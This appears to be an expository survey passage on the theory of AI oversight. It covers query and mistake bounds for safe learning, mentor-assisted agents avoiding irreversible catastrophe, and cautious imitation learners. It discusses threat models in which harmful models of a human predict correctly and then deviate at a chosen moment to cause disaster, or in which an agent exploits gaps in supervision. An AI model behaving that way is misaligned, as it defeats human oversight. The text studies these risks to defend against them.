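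For price limits, Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula gives a total of 19 requests and mistakes if the learner may make 19 mistakes, 70 if it may make three, 181 if it may make two, and 1,413 if it may make one. Permitting no mistakes adds another 998,586, for a total of 999,999.

These trade-offs depend on somebody noticing the mistakes. A KWIK learner sees the right answer only when it asks, whereas Littlestone and Sayedi et al. both assume that the learner always finds out when it was wrong. This requires no extra oversight if people notice the mistakes anyway, as when a user spots an unwelcome charge on her bill. But if a person has to check every answer to catch the wrong ones, each check is a query, and the learner that "makes no requests" uses one query per case.

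### Asking for zero significant mistakes

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for guarantees that after a certain period "the system makes zero significant mistakes", because even a small mistake can be catastrophic in safety-critical systems. It cites KWIK learning as a precedent.

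According to the agenda, efficient KWIK learners are known, but only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules and linear rules with few features. Better algorithms would not always help. The bounds above show that, for a class like the price limits, no algorithm that may never be wrong can avoid the 999,999 requests if the cases come in the worst order.

An agent that must avoid only "significant" errors can need far fewer requests. Suppose the user doesn't mind if the agent misjudges her limit by up to $10 in either direction. The agent then needs to ask only about prices more than $10 above the highest she has allowed and more than $10 below the lowest she has refused. Each answer narrows the range in doubt by at least $10, so 1,000 requests are enough. This works because a purchase slightly over the limit does only slight harm. Tolerating small errors doesn't help when a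 single catastrophic action resembles harmless ones.

The condition "after a certain period" is harder to satisfy. Littlestone's bound limits the number of mistakes a learner makes but not their timing, so the last one may come after years of correct answers. A KWIK learner makes no mistakes even at the start, but its last request for an answer can come just as late, so a person has to remain on call.

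Zhang and Chaudhuri also prove an impossibility result. Suppose a company has a written policy that is right except for at most l unknown exceptions, and the number of different cases is unlimited. A learner that follows the policy and remembers each exception it runs into makes at most l mistakes and no requests. If it must make fewer than l mistakes, no finite number of requests is enough, and randomising doesn't help. For example, with one possible exception and no permitted mistakes, every new case might be the exception, so the learner has to ask about all of them.

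### Rules that escape

Some classes can be learned without mistakes using few requests. Li, Littman and Walsh describe a traveller in a network where the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. If a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, then a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. The learner needs to ask for a road's cost only when its features are not a linear combination of those already seen, which can happen at most three times. With ten features it needs at most ten requests, even though there are infinitely many possible weightings.

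This relies on exact answers. When the answers are noisy, the algorithm that Li, Littman and Walsh cite has an upper bound on requests that grows as the cube of the number of features divided by the fourth power of the error allowed in each of the learner's predictions. For ten features and an allowed error of 0.1, that is about 10 million requests, ignoring constants and logarithms, though another algorithm might need far fewer.

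*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) examines a measure that helps explain which classes of rules can be learned this way with a limited number of requests. The *eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which the answers to the earlier cases never settle the next one. For yes/no rules and error-free answers, this is exactly the worst-case number of requests for a learner that may never be wrong. The paper proves that the eluder dimension is finite only if the star number is finite and the class contains no endless series of rules like the price limits, each a little more permissive than the last. Price limits have a star number of 2, which is why active learning handles them well, but they form a very long series of this kind.

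The size of a class says little about its cost. Each of the classes below contains about a million rules.

| Rule | Requests if never wrong | Mistakes if it never asks |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden action | 999,999 | 1 |
| A price limit | 999,999 | 19 |
| Forbidden if it shows any of certain red flags, out of 20 possible | at least 184,756 | 20 |
| Forbidden if an odd number of certain switches, out of 20, are on | 20 | 20 |

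The red-flag figure comes from the 184,756 kinds of action that show exactly ten of the 20 flags. Any one of these could be the only kind allowed, because the flags that matter might be exactly the ten it lacks, and every other kind shows at least one of those. So the learner has to ask about them all. If it may make some mistakes, it needs far fewer requests. Sayedi and colleagues give a method that asks when an action shows exactly one flag still in doubt and refuses the action without asking when it shows two or more. This method makes at most ten mistakes and at most 20 requests.

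The learner needs few requests for the switches for the same reason as for the roads. It can combine the answers to earlier cases to work out later ones, and each request only replaces a mistake it might have made.

### Does oversight look like the cheap cases?

Human oversight mostly doesn't resemble the cases that are easy for such a learner. Many company policies work like the red flags, listing conditions that each rule an action out. Few human judgements flip every time one relevant detail changes, as the switch rule does. Linear functions suit quantities that someone can measure exactly, such as running time or cost, but an overseer who approves or refuses gives only a yes/no answer. If she reports only whether a weighted sum exceeds some cutoff, the eluder dimension becomes infinite, as Li, Foster and colleagues note.

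Neural networks are no better. The usual building block of a network is a unit that outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cutoff, after which the output rises with the sum. Li, Foster and colleagues show that the minimum number of requests for a single such unit grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs and weights of total size at most 1, a learner that must always tell an output of 0 from one of 0.01 can need nearly 10 million requests.

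The worst order of cases, on the other hand, may be avoidable. If a million purchases arrive at random prices, the agent needs to ask only when a price falls between the highest allowed and the lowest refused so far. The chance of this is at most 2/t for the t-th purchase, so the agent can expect to make at most about 28 requests over the whole million, with no mistakes. Random order doesn't help a learner looking for one forbidden action, which still has to ask about every action it hasn't seen before. An overseer also can't count on random order when the agent is looking for gaps in her supervision, as the Road Runner agent in effect did when it found a kind of death that the Blocker didn't recognise.

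All these figures also assume that the right rule is among the candidates and that people answer correctly. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same agenda, calls the first assumption one of the main problems with the approach, because the learner has to be able to represent its hypotheses and the actual universe is too large for it to represent. Taylor and colleagues mention a version of KWIK that partly relaxes this assumption, but in that version the number of human labels can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. A single wrong answer from a person makes the enumeration algorithm permanently delete the right rule. The algorithm may then answer wrongly without asking, and it can detect the error only if later answers eliminate every rule it has left.

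## Exploring where a mistake cannot be undone

The learners described so far could ask for answers or had someone to correct their mistakes. Most reinforcement learning agents have neither kind of help and learn what an action does by taking it. That works in a game that restarts after each loss, but a surgical robot or a self-driving car can do harm that no later action can undo.

### Heaven or Hell

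*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the simplest version of this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a high reward in every later round, the other leads to a low one, and the agent can't undo either choice.

Here again, the agent faces two possible worlds that it can't tell apart before it acts. The first action leads to Heaven in one world, and the second does in the other. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, it ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other, so in one of them that probability is at least one half. A learner looking for a forbidden action could tell its worlds apart by asking enough questions, but without a mentor this agent can find out only by acting, and it can't undo a mistake. A single query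 to a mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven removes the risk.

Learning theory usually avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some authors assume that the environment resets after each attempt, and others assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. A third approach judges an agent only by how well it does from its present position. By that standard, an agent permanently trapped in a bad state counts as successful if all its remaining actions are equally good.

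*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) argues that essentially every real system with irrevocable decisions breaks the first two assumptions. For instance, a robot that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back. The paper's learning methods need a map of which states lead to which, but such a map would not solve Heaven or Hell, where an agent may know that both doors lock behind it but not which room is which.

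### Agents that must try everything

The third approach is very lenient, but it is still dangerous to aim for. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program can describe, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its position at that point. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. They assume the true environment is hard enough that no course of action earns near-maximal rewards forever.

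The proof first shows that the agent must try every course of action infinitely many times. Suppose it tries one, such as jumping off a roof, exactly five times and then never again. A second environment could behave just like the real one until the sixth jump, then give the maximum reward forever. A program can describe this environment, so the guarantee covers it. But because the agent never jumps a sixth time, it has the same experience in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second, it therefore misses the maximum reward forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies to any finite number of jumps.

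If each attempt carries at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving an endless series is zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if opportunities for such attempts stop arising. An agent that no longer has any way to get itself destroyed has lost most of its power to act in the world, which is what Cohen and colleagues mean by "incapacitated". One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Because he never tested it, he never ruled out that he was missing something wonderful.

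This result applies to every agent with the guarantee, however intelligent, but it gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. It doesn't apply to agents that give up the guarantee. For example, AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones, may at some point judge that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and stop.

Cohen and colleagues instead aim for an agent that does at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't establish how much oversight the agent needs.

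### A model with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set out a model in which oversight can be measured by counting an agent's queries to a mentor. In each round, the agent observes an input describing its situation, then either acts on its own or queries the mentor and takes the action the mentor would take. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's.

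The chances of surviving each round multiply, so a risk of one in 10,000 per round leaves a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 100,000. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per round go to zero, so a learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds counts as excellent. But in this model, the total added risk has to go to zero. The agent also never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

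The mentor only has to know one safe action, which is less demanding than recognising every dangerous one, as the overseer had to in the Atari experiment.

To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which says that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x. The assumption is that, on input x, the payoffs of m(x) and m(x′) differ by at most

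L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant that says how quickly advice goes stale with distance. If a radiologist would leave a 3 mm spot on an X-ray alone, leaving a 3.1 mm spot alone is probably almost as safe. Should the risk jump at exactly 3 mm, a description by size alone would break the assumption, and the agent would need one that treats the two spots as far apart.

### Why a few queries are not enough

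Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that even with local generalization, worst-case regret goes to 1 as the run gets longer if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the worst case, an agent on a long run is almost certain not to survive, although the mentor would be certain to. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

In the proof, the input is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The proof divides the range into f equal sections and uses a coin toss for each section to decide which action is safe there. The safe action always has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section, but falls towards the middle as steeply as L allows, to a minimum of 1 − L/(2f). Because the two payoffs are equal at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without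 violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

An agent with q queries leaves at least f − q sections unasked. In those it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. A wrong action carries an average risk of L/(4f). Over T rounds, the chance of survival is therefore about

exp( −L × T × (f − q) / (8f²) ).

With a million rounds, 1,000 queries, 30,000 sections and L = 1, at least 29,000 sections contain no query, and these hold about 967,000 rounds. The agent chooses wrongly in about 483,000 of those rounds, and each wrong choice carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 120,000. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore about four, and the chance of avoiding any is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. This chance is an average over all the ways the coins could fall, so at least one arrangement of safe actions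 gives the agent a chance that low or lower.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With 1,000 sections the agent could ask once in each and know everything. With a million, a wrong action would be so mild that an agent choosing wrongly in every round would still survive with a probability of at least 61%. The proof uses roughly the geometric mean of queries and rounds, which is about 32,000 here. That choice makes the limit come out right, but it isn't the most lethal one for these numbers. With 2,000 sections, the agent's chance of survival is less than one in a trillion. Even an agent with 30,000 queries has a worse than even chance if there are 60,000 sections. (The published proof rounds generously and would give about 80% in place of the 2%, which makes no difference to the limit.)

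The theorem's lower bound is valid, but it assumes a mentor with a separate, arbitrary verdict for each section, like someone following a list of 30,000 unrelated instructions. The VC dimension of the class of possible mentors equals the number of sections, and it grows without limit as the run gets longer. The theorem also assumes the world is as dangerous as L allows. At L = 0.01, the agent has a 96% chance of surviving the same million rounds with 1,000 queries.

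### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues also prove, in two cases, that a mentor can be enough when the mentor's policy comes from a simpler class that the agent knows. In the first case, the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are *smooth*, meaning no small region of inputs comes up much more often than it would if they were spread evenly. In the second, an adversary may choose every input, but the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that answers every time and is always corrected. The Littlestone dimension is 19 for a million possible price limits and infinite if the limit can be any real number.

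Learning is already known to be possible under these conditions when no mistake is fatal. By the theorem, adding a mentor and local generalization makes it possible even when mistakes can be fatal.

The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard method, with a check for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. The algorithm queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, which keeps the number of wrong actions small. For the check, the agent looks for an earlier input, close to the present one, on which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. Otherwise, by local generalization, a wrong action adds risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

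Ignoring constants and logarithms, the recipe gives these figures for a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1 and L = 1. The agent makes a random query in one round out of ten, for a total of 100,000. It also queries whenever the nearest suitable example is more than 0.0001 away, which adds at most about 10,000 queries. It still takes about 100 wrong actions, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001, for a total risk of at most about 1%.

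Examples spread out as the number of dimensions grows. About ten examples spaced 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at that spacing takes ten billion. The agent therefore has to accept examples much further away, and to compensate it has to query at random more often so that it takes fewer wrong actions. In ten dimensions, the recipe accepts examples 0.27 away and makes random queries in 72% of rounds. It then takes about two wrong actions, which can add up to a 52% risk.

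In general, for inputs of dimension n, the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues reduce the number of queries to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with regret shrinking slightly more slowly. For a million rounds, with constants and logarithms dropped, the bounds are:

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, 2024 bound | 100,000 | 720,000 |
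| Added risk of catastrophe, 2024 bound | 1% | 52% |
| Queries, 2025 bound | 32,000 | 534,000 |
| Added risk of catastrophe, 2025 bound | 3% | 53% |

All four query bounds are *sublinear*, which means that queries become a vanishing share of rounds as the run gets longer. That alone gives little indication of how many queries a run of a particular length needs. The 2025 paper calls its rates "only barely sublinear" when the dimension is large. Under the 2024 bound, reducing the ten-dimensional risk to 1% would take 10⁴² rounds. The dropped logarithms also matter, since a single factor of log T would raise the 1% in the table to 14%.

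These are upper bounds, so the true minimum may be far lower. The theorem about sections doesn't rule this out, because it relies on a mentor whose policy gets more complex as the run gets longer. If the construction stops at d sections, the agent still has to ask roughly once in each, so some classes of VC dimension d need about d queries. For VC dimension 10, one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the worst-case minimum is known only to lie between about ten and some tens of thousands of queries.

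These results depend heavily on local generalization. Without it, every wrong action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake, like the learner that may say "I don't know" but must never be wrong. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that in that case no algorithm can succeed in general with a sublinear number of queries, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

### Agents that must also earn reward

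An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe doesn't have to be useful. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments that never reset and where some moves are irreversible. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, and regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, regret grows in every round that follows.

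The algorithm is the same as before, but the proof is new. It splits the agent's shortfall into the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the states the agent visits and the loss from being in worse states to begin with. A wrong move can lose at most all the reward in the remaining rounds, so the second loss is at most T times the added risk that the earlier theorem bounds. With a 3% risk and a million rounds in one dimension, the agent loses at most about 32,000 of a possible million units of reward, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In ten dimensions, the bound allows a loss of more than half the possible reward.

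Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already given a regret bound, under different assumptions, for agents that earn reward in environments with traps. The agent is given N hypotheses, one of which correctly describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour, and there are finitely many states and actions. The mentor never enters a trap and, in each state, has at least some minimum probability of choosing an action that is best in the long run, but may otherwise perform badly. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It discards hypotheses that have become improbable, and delegates to the mentor whenever any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action the agent intends.

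This agent can end up far better than its mentor, since it learns from the mentor what is safe and works out for itself what is best. The bound on its delegations grows only as the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is about 32 for a million rounds, but it also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Multiplying these factors gives about 1,000 delegations for ten hypotheses and 32,000 for 100, before further factors for the number of actions and the quality of the mentor. The counting argument gives a lower bound of only about seven yes/no answers for telling 100 hypotheses apart, so here too the true minimum could be much lower.

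*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the finite list and allows any environment that a program can describe, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter did. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow for an enormous loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a threshold. Mentors also take over at random times, for increasingly long stretches, so that the agent can learn from them.

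Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's performance approaches or exceeds its best mentor's in almost all rounds, and that the number of exploratory mentor steps grows as T^(2/3) log T. This growth is sublinear in any dimension, but the constants depend on how far ahead the agent plans. Under their schedule, around the millionth round, the agent acts for about 100 rounds on average before a mentor takes over. If the agent plans about ten rounds ahead, the mentor stays for 23 rounds and so acts nearly a fifth of the time. If it plans 100 rounds ahead, the mentor stays for 230 rounds and acts 70% of the time.

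In return, the agent's own decisions will never be the first to cause a catastrophe that a short program can recognise, as long as the imagined loss is large enough. The required loss doubles with each extra bit in that program. The guarantee applies to good novelties as well as bad ones, so it also keeps the agent from doing useful things that no mentor has done. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its beliefs cover all computable environments.

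### Does asking make an agent self-sufficient cheaply?

At the ICML machine learning conference, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) summed up their result by saying that the algorithm avoids catastrophe with high probability and "gradually becomes self-sufficient". Their theorems don't support the further conclusion that the agent needs only a modest amount of human help at the start and can then manage by itself.

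What they show is that the share of rounds with a query goes to zero as the planned length of the run increases. Within a single run it need not fall at all. In the one-dimensional version of the 2025 algorithm, an agent set up for a million rounds makes random queries in about 3% of them, as often at the end as at the beginning. Setting it up for 100 million rounds lowers the share to 1%, but raises the total from 32,000 queries to a million. At 0.8 seconds per answer, the pace of the human in Pong, that is a rise from seven hours of work to nine days without a break. In ten dimensions, the share reaches 1% only for a run of 10⁴⁴ rounds. (A standard trick, restarting the algorithm with a longer planned run each time, makes the share fall in stages, but the total still grows.)

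The results also don't show that an agent facing irreversible mistakes needs constant supervision. The lower bound implies this only when the mentor's judgements are as irregular as a list of coin tosses. If people's judgements about danger follow a simple rule, the agent could need few queries, though nobody has shown an algorithm that achieves this in many dimensions. The 2025 paper suggests saving queries by starting the agent off with existing records of what mentors did, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

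A more practical obstacle is that the agent has to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. The proofs assume that it measures distances between situations perfectly, but Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. Plaut adds in the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied this problem widely for tasks such as image classification but less for agents.

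*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark for coding agents in which some tasks lack information that the agent can get by asking a human. Agents that have all the information from the start solve 80–90% of tasks within three attempts, while agents that have to ask for what is missing solve at most about 30%. They often fail to notice that they need something they can't find out for themselves. Missing information in a coding task is not the same as danger, but an agent that overlooks the first may well overlook the second, and then it makes few queries because it doesn't recognize when it should ask.

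The guarantees also depend on the mentor. An agent with zero regret may still cause a catastrophe if the mentor would cause one, and the mentor must respond to the same situation in the same way every time. The testers who let most dangerous commands through were judging an agent's proposals, whereas a mentor shows what to do without seeing a proposal first. Demonstrating may be easier to do well, but it takes more effort per query than clicking "approve".

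An agent can sometimes do without a mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical, and study an agent that can always safely do nothing. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that is known to work in familiar situations, and similar situations have similar rewards. The algorithm limits how unfamiliar a situation may be, with a wider limit for longer runs, and the agent does nothing beyond that limit. Within it, the agent acts unless the results so far show that acting would do harm. When situations keep coming from the same source, the agent's average regret goes to zero without any queries, although the bound again grows exponentially with the dimension.

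This requires some familiar situations to start from. Liaw and Plaut also consider a run in which every situation is far from anything familiar. Acting might always earn 1, or it might lead to a huge loss, and the agent can't find out which without acting. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, except that the agent may decline to choose. No algorithm can guarantee low regret here. The agent's best option is to do nothing in every round, which is safe but earns no reward.

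## Imitating a human who is asked only when models disagree

An agent can keep many models of how a human behaves and ask the human whenever the models' predictions differ. Unlike an agent that asks when a situation is too far from familiar ones, it doesn't need a reliable measure of distance. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an agent of this kind, which receives no reward and only tries to act as the human would. The paper's theorems cover settings that never restart, such as a sales representative's email exchanges with clients, where a relationship that goes wrong can't be started over.

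The researchers presented the work on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that training may select a system that behaves well only until it can pursue some other goal. A harmful model of the human could predict correctly for years and then make one false prediction, timed to cause a disaster. If the agent is also considering a correct model, the two models disagree at that moment and the agent asks the human.

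### Acting on the lowest estimate

The agent starts with a list of candidate models, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. Each model has a prior weight, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the human act. At each step the agent ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, so a smaller α keeps more models. The agent then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the human to act.

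Suppose the agent has kept three models, which assign probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70% to a sales representative offering a client a discount rather than holding the price. The agent offers the discount 50% of the time, holds the price 30% of the time, and asks her 20% of the time. If the 60% model is right, clients get the discount 62% of the time, because she sometimes offers it when the agent asks her.

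Cohen and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated travel agency with three clients, who quit once their restaurant recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The agent had 531,441 candidate models and used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the human about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so the human made about 4% of the recommendations.

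### What the agent won't do

The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models it keeps assigns to that action. As long as the true model of the human is among them, this probability is never higher than the human's. The human also acts when asked, which happens with probability θ. The total probability of an action is therefore at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the human in charge, so an action the human would never take has probability zero.

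Over many steps these factors multiply. If θ stays at 20%, a bad sequence of 100 actions could become up to 1.2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 80 million times. The main safety theorem, which holds as θ changes, shows that events become arbitrarily unlikely under the agent if they are unlikely enough under the human, but the required probability can be extremely small. With ten equally weighted models, two actions, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the theorem's limit on the agent's probability falls below 1, and so rules something out, only if the human's probability is below about one in 10^345,000. (For a run this short, doubling the human's probability 1,000 times gives a better limit, a factor of about 10³⁰¹.) In practice, the guarantee is most useful for things the human would never do.

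It also requires the true model to be on the list and to stay among the models kept. A true model with prior weight w stays with probability at least 1 − α/w, so setting α = w/100 keeps it with probability at least 99%. Choosing α this way requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for making one. They also acknowledge that in many real settings no model on the list will match the human exactly.

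### How often the agent asks

For A possible actions, Cohen and colleagues proved that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum is over infinitely many steps, so θ has to shrink, but the total number of queries can still be infinite. For example, if θ falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the sum of cubes is finite. The agent then makes about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion, and the total keeps growing without limit.

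This can happen only if the models are uncertain about what the human will do. When every model predicts a single action with certainty, the agent never decides at random whether to ask, so θ is always 0 or 1 and θ³ equals θ. The formula then bounds the expected number of queries. For the ten models above, the bound is 500 billion, but the agent would make at most nine queries, like the enumeration algorithm with ten rules. For the travel agency, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

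Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. The bound is only an upper limit, so a cautious imitator might not need to ask this often.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier agent with a still weaker guarantee. This agent earns reward and keeps models of both the world and its mentor. It collects the most probable world models until their total probability reaches, say, 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples one world model and one mentor model according to its beliefs. It hands over control if, under those two models, the mentor would beat the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin.

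Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero, but they give no rate. A probability of 1/log t also goes to zero, yet it would mean about 79,000 queries in a million steps and 51 million in a billion. The 2021 theorem rules out such a slow decline.

### Christiano's hard case

The Alignment Forum post prompted a long discussion of the resources the method would need. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, began with a case in which even a perfectly predictable human has to answer many questions. The case has N equally likely models, one of which is true, and N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. Usually the model that disagrees is a harmful one, and the disagreement is a false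 alarm. On one unknown decision, it is the true model, and all the harmful models output the same catastrophic action.

As in the problem of the one forbidden action, the agent can't tell the true warning from the false ones, so the search can take about N queries, or 1/w. Cohen agreed and said his own bound was worse. Christiano thought the true model's weight was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), the weight of a model 100 trillion bits long if each bit halves the prior weight. If queries grow in proportion to 1/w, no human could answer them all.

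Cohen replied that the example was unrealistic as a picture of the whole learning process. He argued that most wrong models fail early. If half of them fail at each answer, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The remaining wrong models would be those that predict the human well until an opportunity to deviate arises. The number of queries would then depend on how much prior weight those models have compared with the true one.

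Vanessa Kosoy, who had earlier proposed the delegating agent for environments with traps, sketched an algorithm that uses this comparison. It assumes that there are two possible actions, that the human and all models are deterministic, that the true model has prior weight at least w, and that the harmful models together have prior weight at most m. It also assumes that predictions based only on harmless models are safe, and that asking never makes a safe course of action unsafe.

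The algorithm adds up the prior weights of the remaining models that predict each action. If one side leads by more than m, or the other side has no models left, the agent takes the leading action. Removing the harmful models couldn't change that result, so the prediction is as safe as one based on harmless models alone. Otherwise, the agent asks. While the remaining weight is much larger than m, it asks only when the sides are nearly tied, so each answer eliminates almost half of the weight. After that, each answer still eliminates at least one model. The number of queries is therefore roughly

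log(1/m) + m/w.

With w = 10⁻⁹ and m = 10⁻⁶, about 20 queries reduce the remaining weight to 2m. At most 2,000 models of weight w can share that weight, so about 2,020 queries are enough. Asking whenever any two models disagree could take nearly a billion queries. In Christiano's hard case, the harmful models have almost all the weight, so m/w is about N and the sketch saves no queries.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for deterministic humans, given the assumptions. For humans who behave partly at random, he expected on the order of (m/w)² queries, or a million in the example, because a harmful model could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one clearly false prediction. Nobody in the discussion proved this estimate, and Cohen warned that extending the argument might not be straightforward, since probabilities that shrink to zero can still have an infinite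 sum.

### How common are harmful models?

The remaining disagreement was about m/w. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that this ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean about 10³⁰ queries. He argued that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended one took 100 more bits to specify than a harmful one.

Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter than a harmful one. A harmful model has to predict what the human would do and also compute when to deviate, so removing the second part should leave a simpler, honest model. Christiano replied that part of a program can take longer to write down than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Cohen also expected many harmful models to deviate at the same, most valuable moments, when one query to the human would expose them together. Christiano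 thought competent models would deviate at different times if the most valuable moments were the most likely to trigger a query.

These are estimates about a prior that nobody has written down, and the discussion ended without agreement. Kosoy's safety assumptions are also open to question because, as another comment in the discussion points out, actions recommended by different models can be dangerous in sequence even if each model is harmless. Christiano also brought up the computation required, since efficient learning methods probably run one model most of the time, and this scheme could need to run m/w of them.

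### Long chains of delegation

Christiano's second question was whether the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 1/ε to keep the risk of catastrophe at most 1 + ε times what it would be with the human in charge. He thought so. Cohen doubted that any method could do better but had no proof, and his theorems don't show how to reach an arbitrarily small ε. The 1/ε rate is therefore a conjecture and hasn't been proved as either a lower or an upper bound.

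The size of ε matters for a scheme called HCH, in which a person answers a hard question with help from copies of herself, who can consult further copies. If an imitator replaces her in 1,000 places and each replacement can raise the risk by 1% (ε = 0.01), the total can rise by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. To keep the factor below three, ε has to be about 1/1,000. For N consultations, ε may need to be as small as 1/N. If the number of human answers needed to train the imitator grows as 1/ε, training takes about as many answers as there are consultations, and the scheme saves labour only if people use the same imitator for many questions. Christiano suggested that a predictor trained on what people would do elsewhere in the tree of consultations might avoid the need for such a small ε, but he hadn't worked out how.

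### How demonstrations grow with the length of a task

Researchers have proved lower bounds for imitation in a simpler setting, where the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, H. The human demonstrates complete runs of H actions, and regret is measured per run.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that with S possible states, N demonstrations and runs of H steps, every method has a regret of at least about S × H²/N on some task. In their construction, the human's action keeps the run going and any other action ends all reward. Many states are so rare that the demonstrations miss a good share of them. At any given step, the agent meets one of these missed states with a probability of about S/N and has to guess. A wrong guess loses the reward for the rest of the run, which is on average about half of the run. This can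 happen at any of the H steps, which gives the second factor of H.

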